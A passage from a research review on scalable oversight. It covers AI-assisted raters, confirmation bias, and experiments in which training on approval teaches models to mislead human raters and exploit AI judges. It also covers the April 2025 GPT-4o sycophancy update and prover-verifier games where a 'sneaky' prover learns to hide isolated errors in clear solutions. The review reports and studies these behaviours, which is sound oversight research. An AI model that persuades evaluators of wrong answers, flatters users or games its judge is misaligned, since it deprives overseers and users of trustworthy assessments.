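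Worledge and colleagues counted appropriate reliance when an assisted student followed a correct recommendation on a case that an unaided student got wrong, and over-reliance when an assisted student followed an incorrect recommendation on a case that an unaided student got right. Over-reliance affected only a few cases for each requirement, and appropriate reliance outweighed it. The accuracy figures for each requirement imply that the assistant made roughly 100 wrong recommendations, and the students caught most of them.

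Students using the assistant were often more accurate than either the students or the assistant alone. On the debtor's address, for example, unaided students were right 85% of the time, the assistant 89% and assisted students 92%, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The largest improvements came where students had to find particular facts in many pages of evidence. Errors about the balance of the debt fell by 62%. Students barely improved at checking whether the sum requested matched the original complaint, where they already knew which pages to compare.

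Several things could explain why verdicts did less harm here than in the DeepMind experiments. A court file is a closed set of documents, and a student can confirm that a complaint gives a date by reading the quoted passage, whereas a fact-checker also has to judge whether a web page is reliable. The students had more training than DeepMind's raters. The assistant was also right about 93% of the time, so the students saw far fewer mistakes than raters did on DeepMind's 280 hardest sentences. No group saw the quotations without the recommendations, so the study can't show whether the recommendations added anything.

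A related experiment suggests that AI can help readers just by pointing to the text. Nielsen (2025) compared two kinds of AI help with legal documents and found that highlighting made law students more efficient, while summaries alone made no difference. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality.

### Confirmation bias in oversight

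Raters who check an answer may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues began *Confirmation Bias* (2026) with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. People who talked to a language model in that experiment answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues credited this improvement to strategies such as cross-examining the model.

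Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of the attempts at factual questions. People who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise copied the model. The correlation can't prove this, because people probably also ask more about questions they find hard.

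However, a person could outscore both the model and their own unaided work with the suggested strategy, copying the model's answer whenever they are unsure, without evaluating any arguments. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%, while a model scores 60%. If the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't, the person can score 72% with this strategy. If the model improves to 98%, the person can score 98.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points better than the model alone.

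In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people two-option specialist questions on which a model alone scored 75%. People who talked to the model scored 69%, and those who first read its arguments for both options scored 73%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the work, reports that these arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

Participants in the main experiment had much more time. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, revised the estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and then gave a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their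 research.

The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were 75% accurate, so anyone who copied every answer would have done at least as well as the average participant after 16 hours of research. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

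Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, although participants moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

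Some of that rise could be rational. Suppose a participant thinks GPT-4's answer is 75% likely to be right, and research would expose a wrong answer 40% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research turns up no contradiction, the estimate should rise to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%

People's estimate of the chance that GPT-4 is right should rise when their research exposes no error, even on questions where GPT-4 is wrong. But if research would expose only 10% of wrong answers, the estimate should rise only to 77%. People who don't know how weak their search is will be too confident in the answer when they find nothing. The experiment had no comparison group that did its research before seeing the model's answer. Such a group would have helped to distinguish a weak search from a biased one.

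### When deferring to the assistant is rational

If copying GPT-4 was at least as accurate as 20 minutes of research, raters who defer to it may be acting sensibly. Someone who only wants the right answer should often defer to an assistant with a good record on similar questions, and telling them to think independently could make them less accurate.

But deferring to an AI can be a mistake in some cases even when the AI is more accurate on average. DeepMind's system was more accurate than its human raters overall, but less accurate than they were on the sentences where it was unsure. Accepting the AI's verdict everywhere gave 87.7% accuracy. Using a majority vote of unaided raters for the 280 uncertain sentences raised this to 89.3%, and giving raters search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. Part of the last gain may have come from practice, because the raters in that experiment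 could have taken part before.

This division of labour works only if the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. When Xu and colleagues tried it across their wider range of tasks, accuracy rose by just 0.4 points over the AI alone. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a developer couldn't have used it to decide which questions to send to people.

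Deference also reduces what developers gain by combining several raters' verdicts. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. If all three instead copy an assistant that is right 75% of the time, each rater is as accurate as before, but the majority vote is right only 75% of the time. Quotations seem to preserve much of this independence. In DeepMind's follow-up experiment, raters who had them were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote.

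A detailed AI critique may reduce disagreement among raters. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people who read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper can't establish that the critique caused the closer agreement, but developers who combine AI-assisted verdicts should check for this effect.

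The case for deference is weakest when the rater's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. A rater who always adopts the assistant's verdict adds no information. If the policy learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that the assistant accepts, those answers can get past every such rater. This is especially likely if the assistant is a copy of the policy and misses the same errors.

Developers can ask whether a rater could discover that the assistant is wrong, using what is on the screen and the time available. If the assistant says only that "the storm" is wrong, with 90% confidence, the rater can accept that verdict or ignore it. A rater who instead gets the line where the storm has passed, with a link to the page, can check it in seconds. DeepMind's results suggest that adding a verdict to the quotation can make raters less likely to use the quotation well, even though it is no harder to check.

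An assistant that supplies checkable evidence can still quote selectively. Showing the best evidence on both sides would reduce that risk, but the evidence would have to be brief enough to read, since DeepMind's raters gained nothing from two full arguments.

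## Training on approval, in experiments and in a released product

Most of the experiments so far measured how people or models judged a fixed set of texts. During training, the texts change in response to those judgments, and features that raise approval become more common.

### Which mistakes survive

As Bowkis and colleagues argue, the mistakes that remain after such training tend to be ones people miss. This can happen even if the policy never learns a new way to mislead. Suppose 70% of a policy's answers are right, 15% contain an easy-to-spot mistake, and 15% contain a hard-to-spot one. Raters accept 90% of the right answers, 20% of those with easy-to-spot mistakes, and 80% of those with hard-to-spot ones. After each round, the developer keeps only the accepted answers, and the policy then produces each kind of answer in the same proportion as it appears among them.

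| | Right | Easy mistake | Hard mistake | Wrong answers that raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| After one round | 81% | 4% | 15% | 68% |
| After two rounds | 85% | 1% | 14% | 76% |

The policy is now right more often, but raters accept 76% of its wrong answers, up from 50%, even though they spot each kind of mistake as well as before. A higher rate of false acceptances after training therefore does not by itself show that a policy has learned to mislead. It does mean that more rating of the same kind will remove few of the remaining mistakes.

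Bowkis and colleagues worry most about AI systems that research whether other AI systems are safe. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a shared mistake, as they did with physicists' belief that light travelled through an invisible "aether". But researchers might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after someone has released a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many mistakes in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch.

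The research group Arcadia Alignment measured the effect of selecting for approval in 2026, without training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a weaker model scored them. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a policy drew n of these solutions at random, with replacement, and submitted the one with the highest score. If r is a solution's rank, counting up from the worst, the chance that the policy submits it is

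(r/50)^n − ((r − 1)/50)^n

The judge's five favourite solutions make up 10% of submissions when n is 1 and 65% when n is 10. On visual puzzles, strong selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On programming problems, the judge approved of more submissions, but fewer were right. The study covered only 28 problems, so these estimates are rough, but they show that the same procedure can reward either correctness or its appearance, depending on whether the solutions the judge likes best are also correct.

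### An ordinary training run, judged by people

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on training for approval. The three-minute limit in the ship's captain example comes from their reading task. Earlier researchers had mostly told models to deceive or trained them on deceptive examples. Wen and colleagues instead tested whether a standard training procedure would make a model more convincing without making it more correct.

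For the reading task, they trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's assessments of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

For the programming task, they trained another small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B. They had too few human verdicts to build a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Raters' verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49.

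The researchers then showed people outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer, and raters earned more money for correct verdicts. They estimated the chance that each output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

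| Task and reward | Approval | Raters' error rate | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, assessments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the model having solved the easier questions. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

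If we assume that the share of right outputs stayed the same, we can also estimate from these figures where the extra approval went. Accepting one more wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while accepting one more right output raises approval and lowers error. In programming, approval and error rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the reading task, about 8 of the 9 extra approvals per 100 answers went to wrong answers when the Chatbot Arena reward was used. With the other reward, raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones.

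Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The effect also wasn't limited to a few gullible raters, since between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the model's training, depending on the setup.

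Wen and colleagues read the outputs and found that, before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their selective or invented evidence was more convincing. The model's incorrect programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to reject.

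These changes removed clues, such as contradictions and a lack of detail, that had helped readers spot wrong answers in other experiments. Training on approval rewards a policy for wrong answers that have all the features readers associate with correct ones.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

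They also tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. If a model has learned a persuasive style without representing its answer as false, it may have no hidden knowledge for such a detector to find.

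### What the model could see

For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code for this experiment and reran part of the reading task. They found that the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could only score whether the argument sounded good.

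The policy had also seen too little of the story, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore usually had to guess an answer and then defend it. In the reruns, it chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time instead of guessing separately for each question.

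Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, training on the same kind of reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

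To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but hid the story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. In their rerun of the original code, which also hid the story, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. This time it didn't fall, so the missing story can't be the whole explanation for the earlier drop, although they say elsewhere that it is. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy goes down, but a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is still gaining approval for something other than being right.

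Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward model were part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long passage either, and human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates didn't see the story at all. They also pointed out that they had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and that much popular training software shortens long inputs. They still called the result unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

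This defends the reward model's setup better than the policy's. A rater with three minutes can read about a fifth of the passage, so giving the reward model none of it exaggerates a real weakness. The reward model also lacked the verified quotations that Khan and colleagues' judges had, and the opposing argument they had in debate. Hiding most of the passage from the policy is harder to justify, because it doesn't reflect the evaluator's limits and it prevents the policy from being reliably right.

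Chandna and colleagues' critique has gaps too. They reran only the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, although they found that the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Most importantly, they didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes would fool people.

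The accuracy figures alone can't rule out that training could leave users better off while making raters much worse at catching the remaining mistakes. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, and the share of wrong answers that raters accept rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Out of 100 answers, raters would wrongly accept about 24 before training and 20 afterwards, so users would get more right answers and be misled less often.

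Together, the two versions of the experiment show that training on approval rewards persuasion instead of correctness when the evaluator can't tell whether an answer is correct. A reward model without access to the story about the captain has no basis for scoring the forged orders above an equally well-argued storm, so the policy can raise its reward only by arguing better, whether or not its answer is right. If the reward model has the story, quoting the decisive line can score higher than quoting a line about the weather, so looking for the decisive line can raise the policy's reward.

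### Adding a critic to training

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether an opponent could help a judge keep recognizing correct answers as training went on. Elasky and colleagues had already shown that a critic can help a weak judge, but they didn't train their models on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained solved slightly fewer at first but soon surpassed the judge.

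In one-sided training, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided eight times, independently, whether the final answer was right. The policy's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In debate training, a second copy of the policy wrote a critique before the judge decided. If the solution received a reward of r, the critique received 1 − r. The policy learned both roles at once, and the judge stayed fixed. A third version did not use the judge and rewarded solutions whose answers matched the answer key.

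| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between one-sided training and training on true answers, since (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45. The improvement is only 2 points, and the comparison uses four runs with a critic, three without and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

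After the peak, the reward in one-sided training kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether answers were right. The policy's solutions began to include material aimed at the judge instead of the problem. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop one-sided training, so not having to stop at the right moment matters more than the 2 points.

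The policy's skill at misleading the judge also carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. When it trained on the answer key, its reward was much higher on problems it had practised than on new ones, but this gap was far smaller when it trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

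Two other experiments were meant to help the judge without adding a critic. In one, the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary one-sided training. In the other, the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, and the policy learned to exploit the judge sooner. Neither change gave the judge a reason to doubt a particular step, as a critic does.

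Instructions had less influence than rewards. When the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Apparently, solving the problem was an easier way to win approval than defending an error. With a weakened judge and no critic, though, the policy learned first to ignore the instruction and then to exploit the judge.

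### A critic can mislead too

The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it did so often early in training but rarely by the end. Some of its objections identified steps the solution had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

In early experiments without a length limit, critics wrote more and more and won almost every time because the judge tended to believe long critiques. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's plain-language account of the work. If the judge rejects nearly everything, correct solutions receive hardly more reward than wrong ones, so the policy has little to learn from.

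A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, restored the balance. Critics lost reward in proportion to how far they exceeded it. But the limit also reduced clarity, since a critic that has found a subtle error in a long proof may need 300 words to make a weak judge understand it.

The team can tolerate a misleading critic because it discards the critic after training and keeps only the policy's first answer. It compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a false objection to a correct solution induces an error in the judge, but it may also push the policy to write solutions that can survive such objections. The team is less comfortable with how its critics behaved, because they relied on emphatic language as well as on finding mistakes.

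Another experiment tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. The researchers first trained the critic, using the answer key, to say whether fixed solutions were right, and it learned to do this well. They then rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too reluctant to change its verdict. Either way, a model that can recognise a correct answer may still lack the separate skill of explaining it so that a weaker judge accepts it, and training on approval doesn't automatically teach that skill.

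Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, but their judge became less reliable. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Accuracy rose to a level between those reached by one-sided training and by training on true answers. But the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

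Accuracy was able to rise while the judge got worse because this kind of training compares each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. A general fall in approval therefore does little harm if right solutions still do better than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, but accepts only 25% and 5% after the critic becomes harsh. If 90% of solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 77% to 32%. But right solutions are still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, compared with 30 before, so training continues to favour them.

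Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the starting model. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so they had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Critique length may also have mattered, since Wells and colleagues' critics could write up to 768 tokens, several times Kenton and colleagues' longest limit. Their published comparison rests on a single training run for each method, so it can't settle the question.

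It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy caused by selecting for the judge's approval, but selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that an untrained critic was no better than none. Arcadia's experiment selected among ready-made solutions, which applies weaker pressure than training and can't reveal habits that a policy develops over thousands of different problems. Its untrained critic may therefore not have been tested against a policy that had learned to get past it.

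### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version gave responses aimed at pleasing users, which flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

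The GPT‑4o update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an additional reward. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

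The warning signs before the release were weak. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to revealing the problem because it measured users' approval, which the update had partly trained the model to win.

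This is good evidence that training on approval can change a released product in ways its developer doesn't want. It is much weaker evidence about induced evaluator error, because users' clicks, like raters' choices, are recorded without reasons. A user may click thumbs-up because a response explained something clearly, agreed with a mistaken belief or was kind. OpenAI also changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the clicks.

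Pleasing someone doesn't always mislead them, either. A person who asks for encouragement before an exam may rate a warm reply highly, and would still do so with full information. But a person who is encouraged by the model to quit a job on impulse may approve at the time and regret it a month later. A developer could tell informing from pleasing by asking each of a set of questions with known answers twice, once as a user who believes the right answer and once as a user who believes the wrong one. A policy that informs people would give both users the same answer, while one that pleases them would repeat each user's own belief, telling one that the captain found forged orders and the other that it was the storm.

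Users also differ from paid raters, who have no personal stake in the answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led released systems to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how often training on paid raters' verdicts has the same effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on feedback. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked also became substantially more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The explanation that quotes the real line about the weather but leaves out the end of the storm is an example of paltering. These counts are better evidence than a rise in approval alone,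 although they don't show how many people who gave top ratings came to believe something false.

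## Training models to be easy to check

Training on approval rewards a policy for convincing the evaluator, whether or not its answer is correct. A developer who knows the correct answers during training can reward convincing correct answers differently from convincing incorrect ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems. They trained the policy, which they call the prover, to write correct solutions that the evaluator, a much smaller model they call the verifier, could recognise as correct.

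### Accepting right solutions and catching wrong ones

They define legibility by two conditions. Completeness means the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including the most convincing ones an equally able prover could write.

A verifier can easily meet the first condition alone by accepting every solution, or the second alone by rejecting every solution. To meet both, it must accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. An explanation that gets the forged orders accepted helps meet the first condition, while one that gets the storm accepted violates the second. The training objective therefore already distinguishes explaining from inducing error.

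Soundness has to hold against an equally able prover for the same reason that a fair experiment pairs wrong answers with explanations as good as those for right ones. A policy that can clearly explain the right answer, the forged orders, can probably write just as clearly about the wrong one, the storm.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

The idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In one of its tasks, a verifier had to determine whether an image contained a blue plus sign. A more powerful prover sent it a message and earned reward whenever the verifier answered yes, even if there was no plus. The verifier earned reward for being right. Through training, the prover learned to send a location and the verifier learned to check that spot. When the image had no plus, the prover sent the location of the most plus-like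 patch, and the verifier answered no.

Training rewarded this prover only for persuading the verifier, but the prover still supplied useful evidence because only real evidence was persuasive. By contrast, verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

The outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first and the verifier adapts, any strategy that gives better evidence for true claims than for false ones helps the verifier reject the false ones, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also moved first, and the judge's verdicts became no more accurate. If the verifier must instead commit to a rule before seeing the problem, and the prover then responds, Anil and colleagues prove that the verifier's best rule is complete and sound whenever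 a complete and sound rule exists. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) later brought this game and related ones, with one or more provers, into a single framework and tried them on validating code.

### The game with language models

Kirchner and colleagues used two models from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round had two phases:

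1. The verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, from the starting model and from provers in earlier rounds, and learned to score the right ones higher.
2. The verifier stayed fixed while the prover trained on other problems. Its instructions gave it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earned reward for right solutions with high scores, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions with high scores.

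The sneaky solutions then joined the verifier's training data, so the same trick was unlikely to work in the next round.

The table shows the reward for solutions that score half a point above or below the average for the same problem and role. The last column is for a variant with no roles, which rewards convincingness alone.

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
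| Right, above average | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, above average | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right, below average | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, below average | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the helpful role, the same degree of persuasiveness adds half a point when the answer is right and subtracts half a point when it is wrong. In the variant with no roles, it adds half a point in both cases.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, completeness and soundness hold exactly when play is at an equilibrium, meaning that the verifier has committed to its rule and neither side could gain by changing. If the rule gave any credit to a wrong solution, a sneaky prover could increase its reward by submitting it. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could increase its reward by getting it right.

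The proof assumes that a prover can write any solution and always finds the best one. Real training finds only some of the wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, so the verifier is known to be sound only against the attacks someone has tried. The theorem also requires every solution that fits the prover's role to receive a higher reward than every solution that doesn't, but in the helpful role, an unconvincing right solution receives −1 and a fairly convincing wrong one receives −0.5. A solution counts as "right" based only on its final answer, so the verifier can learn to accept faulty steps that happen to end in the correct number.

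### When a wrong answer copies the style

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the theorem more closely, with a fixed penalty for any solution that doesn't fit the role. It worked worse, probably because the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could score well by recognising the helpful style without checking any mathematics. To test how distinguishable the provers were, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under the stricter reward, this stayed easy throughout. Under the reward in the table, its guesses were almost perfect by the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last.

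A verifier that relies on the helpful prover's style does well as long as only right solutions use it. The style is persuasive and goes with the truth, but it isn't yet legible, because a wrong solution could use it too. Once the sneaky prover copies the style, the verifier has to use something else to separate right from wrong, such as whether the steps follow. A persuasive style is legible only if the verifier still catches wrong answers written in it. Quoting a passage meets this test if a prover defending a wrong answer can find only irrelevant lines to quote, such as one about the weather, and the verifier rejects them.

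By this test, a text's legibility depends on who checks it and how hard the imitator tries. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to attack the verifiers from each round, and later verifiers took longer to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled by two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round.

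The gap in ability between the prover and the verifier can also be too wide or too narrow. The prover produced repetitive nonsense when the verifier was ten times smaller than the one in the main runs. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

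The variant that rewards only convincingness is ordinary training on approval, except that the verifier is retrained between rounds on solutions labelled right or wrong. In the early rounds, training the prover for a high score eventually pushed its accuracy below 20%. Later verifiers generally withstood this training for longer, so labelled mistakes provide some soundness even without a sneaky role. But these verifiers only sometimes became better at resisting deliberately sneaky provers, and people didn't become significantly better at judging the resulting solutions.

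### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that are legible to a small model are also legible to people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors had to judge the whole solution, not just the final answer. Each saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the prover, so higher accuracy means a wider gap between how often people accept right and wrong solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

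Some of the solutions came from a model trained only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. The contractors checked its solutions more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. Their performance declined most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

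Training never rewarded this model for persuading anyone, but its style made evaluators' judgements worse, which counts as induced evaluator error under this report's definition. A policy can therefore induce error by failing to explain a correct answer clearly, as well as by arguing persuasively for a wrong one.

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately when the solutions came from later rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and many more of them were right.

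People became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, but this result comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and worked through the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, since it should have made them more accurate. The finding that people did no better on the convincingness-only variant's solutions comes from the same pilot.

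The sneaky solutions themselves provide better evidence. When GPT-4 rated short portions of them, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so the errors were becoming more isolated. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution says that 9 times 5 is 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 times 5, or 15, and her father's as 5 times 15, or 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a hurried reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept it.

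So for people, the evidence supports completeness better than soundness. A developer would release only the helpful prover, but both provers are the same model given different instructions. During training, that model learned to explain clearly and also practiced hiding a single mistake in a clear explanation.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, their method kept about half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness. The tax resembles overjustification, in which an explanation informs the evaluator but makes the policy's work worse.

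A large enough tax can cancel the benefit. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at roughly 60% and 80%. Suppose, with invented acceptance rates, that people accept 65% of right and 45% of wrong solutions when they are hard to check, and 85% and 20% when they are easy to check. Out of 100 problems:

| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
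|---|---|---|
| 80% right, hard to check | 52 | 9 |
| 60% right, easy to check | 51 | 8 |
| 80% right, easy to check | 68 | 4 |

People are far better at judging the second model's work than the first's, but someone who relies only on accepted solutions would do about equally well with either. That person would do better with a model that avoids the tax, as in the last row.

Part of the legibility tax may come from the experiment's design. The same text had to serve as both the prover's working and its explanation, and the steps that help a model find an answer may differ from those that help a reader check it. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky one.

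Kim and Lee first trained a solver only for correctness. A separate model, the translator, then learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator learned to write convincing proofs of wrong answers. It received the correct answer so that it could avoid it.

| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
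| Solver | 57.0% |
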